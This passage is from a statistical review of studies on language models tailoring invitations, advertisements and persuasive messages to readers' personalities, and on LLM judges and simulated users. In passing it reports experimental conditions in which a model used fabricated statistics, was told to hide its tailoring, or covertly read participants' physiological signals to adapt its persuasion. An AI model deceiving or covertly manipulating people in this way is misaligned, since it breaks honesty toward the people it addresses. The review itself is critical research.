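"Own" is 1 if the invitation comes from the reader's own profile and 0 if it comes from their partner's, so *f* measures fit. The term *mx* corrects for position, as in the earlier section. The last two terms are random effects. "Person" is how much more or less than average someone likes tailored text, and "text" is how much a particular pair of invitations favours the tailored one. The model assumes that each effect follows a bell curve around zero and estimates the curve's width.

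A good match may also matter more for some texts than for others. An invitation that describes a lunch as loud and sociable could attract extraverts and put off introverts, while one that praises the view might appeal to both. If each text appears in both groups often enough, the researchers can let *f* vary between texts as well.

If each person chooses only once, the researchers can't separate that person's lasting taste from chance, so they should leave the person term out of the model. With only a few texts, the estimated variation between them can easily come out as zero by chance, and the confidence interval for *f* may then be much too narrow.

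### Subgroups by personality

Researchers who study personality want to know whether tailoring works better for some people than for others. Suppose 9 of the 10 extraverts in the experimental group choose the tailored invitation, compared with 5 of the 10 introverts. The result for extraverts is significant on its own (*p* = 0.02) and the result for introverts is not. However, the difference between the two groups is not significant (*p* = 0.14), so the experiment does not show that tailoring works only for extraverts.

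Comparing subgroups takes far more people than measuring an overall effect. If a study needs 776 people to detect a 10-point fit effect, it needs about 3,100 to detect a 10-point difference between the fit effects for introverts and extraverts, because each estimate comes from half the sample and both are uncertain. Detecting a 5-point difference takes more than 12,000. Misclassifying people's traits increases the number needed.

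Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Matters*, tested whether people with different personality types prefer different language models. They selected 32 students, eight from each of the four types in the Keirsey sorter. Four students of each type worked with GPT-4 and four with Claude 3.5. Everyone completed four tasks, such as analysing data and writing a poem, and rated how helpful the model was from 1 to 5. Neither model had information about the students' personalities, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer tailored text.

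GPT-4 and Claude received nearly identical overall ratings, 3.87 and 3.85. But "Rationals", the analytical type, rated GPT-4 higher, while "Idealists", the imaginative type, rated Claude higher. Yunusov and colleagues describe both effects as large, at 1.31 and 1.44 standard deviations.

Those figures are hard to interpret. Both match a calculation that treats each model's four task averages as its observations. The standard deviation then measures how much the tasks differ, whereas the usual benchmarks for a large effect are based on how much people differ. In the published table of averages, the gap is 0.75 rating points for each type. Dividing it by the typical spread of individual ratings gives about 0.6 for Rationals and 0.85 for Idealists.

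The paper reports no *p*-values or confidence intervals for these effects, but its table has enough data to estimate them roughly. Even if each person's four ratings were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.3 to 1.8 points for Rationals and from about 0 to 1.5 for Idealists. The contrast between the two types is stronger evidence, because their gaps are in opposite directions. If a person's ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the *p*-value for that contrast is about 0.07, before adjusting for the fact that these were the two most different of the four types.

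The results for individual tasks are weaker still. The table contains 16 comparisons between the models, one for each combination of type and task. The largest gap is 1.75 points, in favour of GPT-4 among "Guardians" analysing data. With four people on each side and ratings as variable as these, the largest of 16 gaps would average about 1.6 points even if no type preferred either model.

The study did several things well. Participants didn't know which model they were using, worked under supervision and did the tasks in random order. Yunusov and colleagues also published the averages and standard deviations for every cell, so others can check their conclusions. Their suggestion that similar averages might conceal opposite preferences is worth testing, but four people per cell are too few to establish it.

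### Several tests, and stopping at the right moment

Each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If the walking-group researchers test all five traits separately and none matters, they have about a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each trait would need a *p*-value below 0.01. This makes small studies even less likely to detect a real effect, so choosing one trait in advance is usually better.

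Timm and colleagues examined at least ten characteristics of their participants and debates, including the five personality traits, age, gender and which side the chatbot argued. They kept gender and the chatbot's side in their main analysis because those two were significant. Women changed their opinion in the intended direction about 51% of the time and men about 31%. With ten independent tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant by chance. The gender difference could be real, but it needs to be tested in a new sample.

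Checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it becomes significant causes the same problem. After 14 choices out of 20, the researchers might add a few more people. If the next three also chose the tailored invitation, the total would be 17 out of 23, with a *p*-value of 0.035. But three people with no preference would all choose it by chance one time in eight. Testing at five evenly spaced points during a study raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. Researchers can look early without raising the rate if they plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold, such as 0.016 at each of five checks.

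Preregistration makes these decisions visible. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan that states the main comparison, the sample size, when they will stop, whom they will exclude and how they will treat ties. For the walking group, the plan should name the gap between the two groups as the main result. Otherwise, the researchers could report whichever comparison looked better, such as the experimental group's share against 50%. They can still explore other patterns, as long as they report them as exploratory. Preregistration doesn't increase the power of a study of 20 people.

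### When a study finds no difference

*Tailored Truths* comes closest to testing tailoring in its comparison of simple and personalised debates. GPT-4o-mini tried to change the participant's opinion in both, but in the personalised debates its prompt also contained the person's Big Five scores and demographic details, with an instruction to use them. Participants moved towards the model's position in 34.0% of personalised debates and 42.7% of simple ones. Timm and colleagues write that this "strongly implies there was limited or negative value" in personalising.

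The data are too uncertain to rule out a useful benefit from personalising. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. If we treat the two percentages as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of personalising runs from about −33 to +15 points. The same people took part in both kinds of debate, which may narrow the interval a little.

The most successful version, at 51.0%, combined personalisation with fabricated statistics and had three copies of the model discuss each reply in private. Its main reported advantage was over fixed arguments by human writers, which succeeded 32.1% of the time. The interval for that difference also includes zero, and because the version combined so many changes, the result can't show which of them helped. Timm and colleagues acknowledge both problems and warn against firm conclusions. They sensibly tested every participant in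 all six conditions, in random order, to get more data from 33 people.

To show that tailoring makes no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide what difference would be too small to matter, such as 10 points either way. They can then claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. For the walking group, the 90% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +45 points, so the study establishes neither a preference nor equivalence. If people truly have no preference, testing whether one group's share lies between 40% and 60% requires about 214 people for 80% power, and narrowing the range to between 45% and 55% raises that to about 860.

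At a minimum, researchers can report what their study could have detected. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether talking to a chatbot shifts people's values, reports every non-significant result alongside the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power. Its researchers also warn that with 50 people in each of four groups, they might detect a shift in the average but miss a change in how much people differ. In the walking-group study, the smallest detectable gap between the two groups is a little over 40 points.

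### What small studies are good for

A small study can be convincing if the effect is large. In *MirrorStories*, Yunusov, Sidat and Emami (2024) asked 26 students to rate three short stories each: a fable by a human writer, a generic story by a language model, and a story a model wrote around the student's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests. The personalised stories averaged 4.22 out of 5 and the generic ones 3.37.

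Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.85 points. With 26 students, the gap would miss significance only if the difference between each student's two ratings had a standard deviation above 2.1 points, which is very large on a scale from 1 to 5. Each student also read a different personalised story, so the result didn't depend on one unusually good text.

The main doubts would remain even with 2,600 students. No student read a story tailored to somebody else, so readers might have preferred any story with a named character and concrete details. Students could also recognise themselves in the personalised story. The average appears to include a rating of how personal the story was, which is more a measure of whether readers noticed the tailoring than of whether they preferred it. A control group of 26 students reading stories about somebody else would have added more than a much larger sample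 of the same design.

A small pilot is most useful for finding practical problems. Ten or twenty people are enough to reveal that an invitation displays badly on a phone, that the questionnaire takes too long or that participants can guess the study's purpose. The pilot can also show whether participants understand the question and whether the model keeps to the word limit.

A pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. If the researchers treated the 70% in their experimental group as the true share, they would recruit 47 people for a follow-up study to test whether the share differs from 50%. If the true share were 60%, that study would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the difference. Gelman and Carlin warn that relying on a pilot's estimate in this way is a common mistake, because researchers are most likely to follow up the pilots that happened to give exciting results. The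 walking-group researchers should decide on the smallest effect that would justify collecting people's personality scores, check it against earlier research, and recruit enough people to detect it.

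## Judges who are not the person targeted

Recruiting hundreds of people, measuring their traits and writing a text for each of them is slow and expensive, so many researchers have other people or language models judge the texts. Third-party raters are people who read texts written for others. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. A simulated user is a language model told to answer as a particular person would, usually from a short profile. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), for example, aimed to train a system to rewrite fact-checks for different readers, and used a language model to play those readers to avoid the cost of asking people.

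Researchers rarely test personalised systems with the people they are meant for. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a large language technology conference, and found that only two included a study with real end users.

### What an outsider can judge

A careful outsider who has the profile can say whether an invitation looks as if it was written for an introvert, but can only try to predict whether the introvert who receives it prefers it to the generic one.

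LLM judges can do well on questions of the first kind if they have clear criteria. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two human annotators used the same guidelines to score how badly replies misused stored facts about a user. For instance, a reply might bring up the user's love of lively gatherings in advice about a moody cat. Agreement between the model and the humans, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

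A judge can pick the tailored text without knowing anything about the reader. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used a model to write 2,830 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair followed a list of what a particular user wanted, and the other deliberately avoided it. Several models then had to pick the reply that followed the list, without seeing the list or any information about the user. The best was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic.

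Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what one user wants and what most people want. The quality of the replies probably helped too, since human annotators rated the replies that followed the list about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others about 4.4. If an outside judge picks the tailored walking invitations three quarters of the time, the organisers may have learned only that those invitations are better written.

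### Strangers rating personalised replies

The annotation study by Zhang and colleagues compared third-party raters with LLM judges. In its third stage, models wrote a generic reply to a request and a second reply that used attributes of a real user. The models received only attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant to the request, so they had better information than a working chatbot would. Three annotators saw the two replies in shuffled order for 80 cases. They rated which reply they preferred given each attribute, from 1 (strongly the generic one) to 5 (strongly the personalised one), producing 1,101 ratings.

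The personalised replies tied with or lost to the generic ones in 54.6% of cases, though the average rating of 3.18 was slightly on the personalised side of the neutral 3. Replies by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while those by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, averaged below it.

The five models also served as judges, and all of them were more favourable than the people.

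| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Three human annotators | 3.18 | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama has the highest correlation and also the most inflated ratings. This is possible because a correlation ignores a constant bonus: Llama ordered the replies somewhat as people did, but rated nearly everything as an improvement. (The main text of the paper credits the proprietary models with the best correlation, of about 0.37, which doesn't match its own table.)

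The annotators didn't agree much with one another (the average correlation between two of them was 0.325), which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such raters has a reliability of about 0.59, so even a judge that perfectly captured their shared opinion would reach a correlation of only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59. The best LLM judges reached 0.37, roughly half that maximum. Smaller models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the human ratings did no better, at about 0.3.

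One reason for the inflated scores seems to be that several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to replies that named an attribute, such as one that begins "Given your interest in machine learning". Naming an attribute changed the human annotators' ratings by only 0.03 points, while Claude rated such replies 0.39 points lower. The models that named attributes most often in their own replies also favoured such replies most as judges. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is a good reason not to let the model that wrote the invitations also judge them.

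The three annotators were not the users, so they had to imagine caring about someone else's interests. The results show that LLM judges predict the annotators' opinions badly, but not how well either the judges or the annotators would have predicted the users' opinions.

### Predicting what real users liked

Balepur and colleagues built a tool that reads a researcher's chosen papers, infers a profile, suggests ways to tailor a report to that profile, and then writes the report. They did ask users about it, but first tested it without them. An LLM judge that saw a simulated user's papers picked the personalised suggestions over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. A member of the team checked a sample of these decisions and agreed with 93.3% of them.

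By the usual standards, that judge was reliable. But when five real users tried an early version of the tool, they liked about 60% of the suggestions, whether personalised or generic. The judge was good at recognising which suggestions looked tailored, but its ratings were little help in predicting which ones people wanted. The pilot was tiny, however, and all five users preferred the finished personalised report to a generic one, though they had helped to choose how the tool tailored it.

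In the main study, 21 computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions. They were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. The researchers sorted the complaints by type and tested whether four LLM judges could have predicted them. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one picked at random and one chosen for its similar style. A judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. The LLM judges had the same material as the users, plus six solved examples, but none ever did significantly better than this baseline.

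Accuracy can hide a judge's ability to tell liked outputs from disliked ones. Suppose there are two liked outputs for every disliked one, and a judge flags half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones. It is twice as likely to flag a disliked output as a liked one, yet its accuracy is (½ + 2 × ¾) / 3, or 67%, the same as always answering "liked". So the judges here may have had some ability to tell the two apart. Such a judge could help researchers decide which outputs to show people first, but its verdicts couldn't replace the users' own ratings.

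Some of the complaints would be hard for any outsider to foresee. Users rejected some suggestions because they doubted the tool could carry them out, and disliked some profile statements that were true but about parts of their work they didn't care about.

### Simulated users and the people they stand for

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's demographic details, stated values and description of how they wanted an AI to behave. In one version, it read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, following the same instructions as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial. The researchers compared the simulated rankings from 1,855 trials with the real participants' rankings.

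As a ceiling, they used the agreement between each participant's own ratings and rankings, described earlier.

| | Simulator reading the human transcripts | Simulator holding its own conversations | The participants themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the person's favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Put two models in the same order as the person did | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
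| Ranked the model in the last position best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

(The second row converts the published rank correlations into percentages.)

Guessing at random would identify the favourite 25% of the time. Always naming the individually tuned model would be right about 33% of the time, judging by the odds that Kirk and colleagues report for the human rankings. That would match the accuracy of the simulator that held its own conversations, without requiring any information about the participant.

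The simulators did much better at ranking the models for the group as a whole. Their estimates of the four models' strengths correlated at 0.98 or higher with the human results, but a high correlation is easier to get with only four models, when the two fine-tuned ones are clearly ahead. The simulator that read the transcripts also reversed the order of those two, ranking the model tuned on everyone's preferences above the one tuned to the individual. This comparison matters most for tailoring, but people had only narrowly preferred the individually tuned model, so the reversal may be due to chance.

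A simulator can be right about a group's preferences and wrong about individuals' because it can recognise what most people like without knowing how one person differs from another. Kirk and colleagues also shuffled the models' positions, so the strong bias toward the first position averaged out across trials, but it could still easily decide the answer in any single trial.

The walking-group study compares how often the tailored invitation wins among readers with the right profile and readers with the wrong one. A simulator could underestimate or overestimate this difference. If it ignored the profile, the tailored invitation would win equally often in both groups, and a real fit effect would not show up. If it relied on stereotypes, it would pick the quiet route for every introvert and produce a large fit effect even if real introverts had no preference.

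A substitute that agrees with the target on 61% of pairs is wrong on 39%. Even if its errors were purely random, the earlier formula for careless answers implies that they would shrink a 20-point effect to 0.22 × 20, or about 4 points, and detecting that would take about 20 times as many participants. Simulated participants are easy to add, but adding more doesn't help if the errors are systematic. The answers of ten thousand simulated extraverts all come from one model, so they mostly give a more precise estimate of that model's habits.

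The simulated conversations differed from the real ones too. GPT-4o tended to raise general policy questions such as universal basic income, while only real people brought up subjects such as abortion and British immigration, or news from after the model's training. It praised the chatbots more than people did and often repeated details from its profile. The chatbots in turn gave it more specific and opinionated replies than they had given people, so the simulator was ranking different behaviour from what the participant had seen. This may partly explain why it did worse than the simulator that read the transcripts.

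### Simulators with better training or more data

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o, now an old model, with a simple prompt. They describe their result as a test of a common but relatively naive method and don't treat it as a limit on what simulators can do.

Several newer projects train models to imitate people. For *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with simulated replies based on a summary of their values and communication style. Of these people, 68.6% called the trained simulator's reply "most similar" or "nearly identical" to their own. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which of two messages the real user had written. Both tests measure whether a model can write like someone. Predicting what that person likes to read is a different task, since someone who writes tersely may still enjoy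 a long, warm invitation.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether a simulator could predict people's preferences. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgements about pairs of chatbot replies, choosing one reply or neither. The simulator received up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements, in some versions with a transcript of the annotator explaining their reasons aloud, and predicted that annotator's answers to new pairs.

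In the setup that the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted which reply the person would choose as less harmful 58% of the time, and which they would choose as more helpful 56% of the time. Without any examples from the person, its accuracy was 48% and 50%. The spoken reasons improved the predictions most, while records of what people clicked on and for how long often made them worse.

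The study included a version of a mismatched condition, in which the simulator saw examples from a different annotator. Its average accuracy fell by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so it had learned something about the individual, but not much, because it did not significantly outperform a rule that always guessed the person's most common answer. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulator was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. The annotators were also judging replies that nobody had tailored to them.

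Anyone who wants to rely on a simulator should test it on people from the study it is meant to replace. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) takes this approach and reports similar experiments on simulated and real participants. The walking-group researchers could have a simulator predict all forty choices before anyone makes them. Since 24 of the 40 people chose the tailored invitation, the simulator would have to beat the 60% accuracy of always predicting "tailored". It should also reproduce the gap between the two groups, because it could reach a high overall accuracy by favoring invitations that are generally good.

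### Cancelling out a judge's bias

*APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping) introduces a benchmark that keeps the LLM judge but removes the reward for sounding personal. In the experiment described earlier, telling a model to write as if it knew the user raised its personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10, even though its overall quality score fell.

The method starts with simulated users who have attributes, such as being enthusiastic or anxious, that show in how they write their requests. It also has a list of properties that a reply can have, such as being persuasive or casual. A hidden table of random numbers, *C*, then decides which attributes go with which preferences. In one run, enthusiastic users may want persuasive replies. In another, they may want the opposite. If *a* is the list of a user's attributes, the user's preferences are

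*p* = *Ca*

and the score of a reply *y* is

*p*₁*J*₁(*y*) + *p*₂*J*₂(*y*) + …

where *J*₁(*y*) is the judge's rating of how strongly the reply shows the first property, and so on. The judge never has to decide whether a reply is personal or good.

Suppose the judge is biased and gives everything a certain model writes 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. When a user wants persuasion, with a weight of 1, the model earns 8 points. When the random table reverses the preference, it loses 8. The entries of *C* average zero and are independent of the user, the request and the untailored reply, so the average contribution of each entry is

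average of *C* × average of (attribute × judge's rating) = 0

however biased the ratings are. Any model that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of zero. If the random preferences are also as likely to point one way as the other, it should beat another such model exactly half the time, not counting ties. This does for a judge's general biases what the yoked control does for the general quality of an invitation.

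A tailored system can score above zero because it can learn the hidden table. It receives feedback from 4,000 simulated training users in each run, then must work out a new user's preferences from two earlier messages. The best system in the main comparison won 1.79 times for every loss to an untailored reply, or 64% of the time. When the researchers told the system the user's strongest preference, it won 74% of the time, so much of the difficulty was working out what the user wanted.

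The zero point holds on average over many random tables, but the experiments used only ten, so small differences from zero could be chance. The judge also has to recognise each property correctly. A general tendency to rate replies as persuasive cancels out, but if the judge mistakes length for persuasiveness, a system can raise its score by writing longer replies for users who want persuasion.

Researchers could use this method to choose between systems that learn preferences from feedback before paying people to read the results. It can't replace human readers, because a language model wrote the users' messages and their preferences came from a random table. The walking-group study tests whether personality is connected to the invitations people prefer, and *APM* removes any such connection by design. A system could do very well on *APM* and still write invitations that real extraverts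 like no more than the generic one.

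## Ratings, money, attitudes and behaviour as outcomes

A walking group's organisers want people to turn up, but asking people to choose between two invitations shows only which one they like better. Someone may prefer the tailored invitation and still stay at home, because the walk is the same either way. To find out what a preference leads to, researchers also ask people to rate texts or name a price, measure their opinions, and record what they do.

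### From liking a text to acting on it

| Outcome | Question for the walking group | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated choice | Which invitation do you prefer? | Whether either invitation is any good |
| Rated persuasiveness | How persuasive is this invitation, from 1 to 7? | Whether it persuaded the person rating it |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay for a place? | Whether the person would really pay that much |
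| Attitude change | How much do you want to join a walking group? (before and after reading) | Whether the person acts on the attitude |
| Action | Did the person come? | Small effects, because few people act |

These outcomes are only loosely related. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites, as a reason to trust ratings, a review that found a correlation of .41 between how persuasive people rated a message and their attitudes or intentions. But at that correlation, ratings share only about 17% of their variation with attitudes and intentions, so a text can easily improve one without the other.

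Actions are the most convincing outcome, but studying them requires the largest samples. Suppose 10% of people who read the generic invitation come to a walk, and the tailored one raises this to 11%. Detecting that difference would take about 14,750 people in each group, compared with 93 to detect a difference between choice shares of 70% and 50%. Clicks are easier to collect but may not reflect what people go on to do. In the Facebook beauty campaign described earlier, matched advertisements led to more purchases but not to more clicks.

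### Real and hypothetical prices

In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a way to get people to name their true price. Suppose the walking group sells places on a guided day walk. Each participant receives $10, reads one invitation and writes down the most they would pay for a place. A computer then draws a random price between $0 and $10. If the price is no higher than the amount they wrote down, the participant buys the place at the random price. Otherwise they keep the $10.

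The bid decides whether the person buys but not what they pay, so honesty is the best policy. If someone who values the place at $4 bids $6, they will overpay whenever the price falls between $4 and $6. If they bid $2, they will miss a bargain whenever it falls between $2 and $4. When every price from 0 to *M* is equally likely, a person who values the place at *v* and bids *b* can expect to gain

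(*vb* − *b*²/2) / *M*

which is largest when *b* equals *v*.

A bid that is $1 too high or too low costs the person an average of only 1²/(2 × 10) dollars, or 5 cents, so they have little reason to work out their value precisely. Some people also mistake the procedure for an ordinary sale and bid low in the hope of paying less. Practice rounds with a cheap item, such as a chocolate bar, can help.

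Hypothetical bids are weaker evidence because people don't have to pay what they bid, and they often name more than they would really pay. Comparing two groups doesn't fully solve this, because if everyone doubles their price, the gap between the groups doubles too. And if tailored text makes people want to sound enthusiastic, the groups will exaggerate by different amounts. The weekly payments in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues were hypothetical, and so are the prices in the next experiments.

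### Matching personality: ratings and prices

Two papers from early 2024 reported gains from matching model-written text to personality. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, 120 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for the high and low ends of a trait. People who were one standard deviation more extraverted favoured the extravert's advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations more. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, and agreeableness had no significant effect. A repeat with 471 people found the same pattern, with effects of 0.16 to 0.29.

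The gains were less consistent when the outcome was an amount of money. In a preregistered experiment, 320 people each saw one iPhone advertisement and one politician's speech about climate action. They rated both texts as more effective when the texts matched their personality or politics. Matching did not significantly change how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

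Only the last of the seven experiments included generic text. Matz and colleagues invited back 297 people whose personality scores they had collected at least six months earlier. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, based on whichever of three traits was most extreme in each person. Each person rated a tailored and a generic advertisement for each product.

For the Rome trip, people rated the tailored advertisement 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale and named a price $58 higher on a slider that ran to $2,000. If the differences between each person's two ratings follow a bell curve, about 56% of people would rate the tailored version higher. When only the first advertisement each person saw was compared, the price gap was $117, although the 95% interval was wide, from about $5 to $230. None of the differences for the trainers was significant.

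Nobody in that experiment saw an advertisement tailored to someone else, so the Rome result may reflect the advertisements' general quality rather than their fit to the reader. The generic prompt asked only for "a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". Asking for one that would suit a disorganised traveller, for example, gives the model a specific theme, which may make the advertisement better for everyone.

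Simchon and colleagues studied political advertisements and one trait, openness. In each of four experiments, British participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5. The first two experiments used real Facebook advertisements, with 440 and 804 people. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for every standard deviation of distance between a person's openness and the advertisement's. In the other two, with about 800 people each, GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten advertisements for people high or low in openness. The same distance lowered ratings by 0.01 points for GPT-3's versions, which narrowly missed significance, and by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's.

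These effects are very small, but Simchon and colleagues argue that they could matter in a close election. They estimate that matching would persuade about 2,490 more people out of every 100,000, but they count anyone who rates an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded. Someone who rates an advertisement 3.1 out of 5 has not necessarily changed their opinion or their vote. The experiments with rewritten advertisements also had no neutral version, although the originals could have served as a rough one.

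### Keeping the content fixed

One reason matching may fail is that a model can change what a text says as well as how it says it. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, noticed this in GPT-4's advertisements for a smartwatch. The version for people low in openness described health monitoring and mobile payments. The version for people high in openness called the watch a timepiece of art and said little about its functions.

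The three experiments had 618 Chinese participants after exclusions. Participants compared messages tailored to people high and low in a trait, and said which was more persuasive, made them feel more positive and made them more likely to act. In the first experiment, the prompts didn't specify what the messages should mention, and there was a matching effect for only one of four combinations of topic and trait. In the second, every prompt listed the features to mention, and nearly all differences between people high and low in the trait were significant, at 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. The third extended this to five new topics, with significant effects in 16 of 18 tests.

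This is decent evidence that matching can affect preferences when the content is fixed. It is weaker evidence that fixing the content caused the improvement, because the two kinds of prompt were tested on different samples in separate experiments, and the one effect in the first experiment was larger than any in the second. The 18 tests come from only six pairs of messages, with three similar questions about each pair. The question about feeling more positive asked people for their impression of their own attitude change and did not measure the attitude itself.

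Xu and colleagues also found that some styles suit a topic regardless of who is reading. On average, people preferred the extravert's message about a music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from the midpoint. The largest matching effect in that experiment was 0.68, which would put introverts about 0.34 below the average, so they would still prefer the extravert's message. Walking groups are sociable too, so an invitation that emphasises company might be better for introverts too. None of the three experiments included a generic message, so Xu and colleagues could not test whether matching improved on a good message written for everyone.

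### Opinions after a tailored message

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions directly in a much larger experiment. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each arguing for one of four policy positions, and 8,587 Americans then answered five questions about the policy. Some had read a generic message, some a message tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, and some a message based on attributes they did not have. A control group read nothing. The attributes were demographic and political, such as age, religion and party, and did not include personality scores.

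| Message | Increase in support compared with no message (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 |

Generic messages were significantly more persuasive than mismatched ones, but tailored messages did not differ significantly from either. The published *p*-value implies a 95% interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailored compared with generic text, so any average benefit was probably less than one point. Tailoring to nine attributes did no better than tailoring to one.

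The pattern resembles one possible explanation of the donation study by Caffier and colleagues, in which writing for a particular audience makes a text slightly worse and using the right profile makes up for some of the loss. But the results varied by issue. On digital privacy, tailored and mismatched messages both raised support by about 8 points and generic ones by 6.4. Without the mismatched group, the difference between tailored and generic messages could have looked like a small benefit of tailoring. On sanctions against China, generic messages raised support by 11.9 points and tailored ones by 7.3, a significant difference.

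The tailored prompt differed from the generic one in more than the profile. It also described the model as a microtargeting specialist and instructed it to hide the tailoring, which may have made the writing more awkward. Comparing tailored with mismatched messages avoids this problem because both used the same prompt.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found a similar result with a different design. Model-written arguments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points on topics that included immigration. Neither tailoring the message nor letting people discuss the issue with the model was demonstrably better than a single generic message at changing attitudes or support for candidates who shared the message's view.

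### Tailoring during a conversation

A chatbot can respond to what a person says, so it has more chances to use personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people took part in short debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic demographic and political information about the participant. GPT-4 with this information was significantly more persuasive than a human opponent without it, raising the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by about 80%.

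That widely cited figure compares a model with people. To test tailoring, GPT-4 with the information must be compared with GPT-4 without it, and the original paper reported that GPT-4 did better with it (*p* = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in an *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated this result. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to +127.6%, *p* = 0.07).

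The corrected result is inconclusive about whether tailoring worked. If half of participants would move towards GPT-4's position without it having information about them, a 48.7% increase in the odds would raise that to about 60%. The interval runs from 49% to 69%, which includes both no effect and a large one. Salvi and colleagues attribute the uncertainty partly to the small number of people in each condition. A condition in which GPT-4 received another participant's details would have helped to separate the effect of fit from that of any general change in how it argued.

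Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalisation alongside other ways of making chatbots more persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), a large study in *Science*. According to Noels and colleagues, they tried three methods of personalisation: telling the model the person's initial attitude, fine-tuning the model, and training a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. These methods had a comparatively small effect. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of eight rhetorical strategies. Noels and colleagues also describe an experiment during the Polish presidential election in which removing personalisation did not make the conversations less persuasive.

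A later experiment varied the chatbot's own personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British participants discuss a motion on a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model an extraverted or introverted personality and a position for or against the motion. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally well. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did and were less satisfied with it, the opposite of what we would expect if people preferred a chatbot with a personality like their own. Matching the participant's personality did not affect how much participants changed their opinions.

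This doesn't rule out a benefit from writing for introverts, since the model received no information about its reader and a chatbot that behaves like an introvert may be hard work to talk to. The walking group's quiet invitation appeals to an introvert without making them keep a conversation going. Eder and colleagues also did not test GPT-5 with its default personality, so they could not tell whether either assigned personality was an improvement.

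### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

In the same experiment, people rated the model as more persuasive when it already agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed. Persuasiveness ratings may therefore partly measure agreement. If tailoring makes a model's text match what people already think, their ratings could go up without their opinions changing.

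Some of the opinion change may be an artefact, because people whose first answer is more extreme than their usual opinion will tend to give a milder one the second time. A milder answer counts as movement towards the model if the person disagrees with it, and away from it if they agree. A group that answered twice without a conversation would show how much of the difference comes from this.

*Sensed but Not Told* treats ratings and attitudes as separate outcomes. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants did not learn until after the second conversation that the chatbot could read these signals.

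| Outcome | Effect of giving the model the signals |
|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7), before people knew | +1.42 points |
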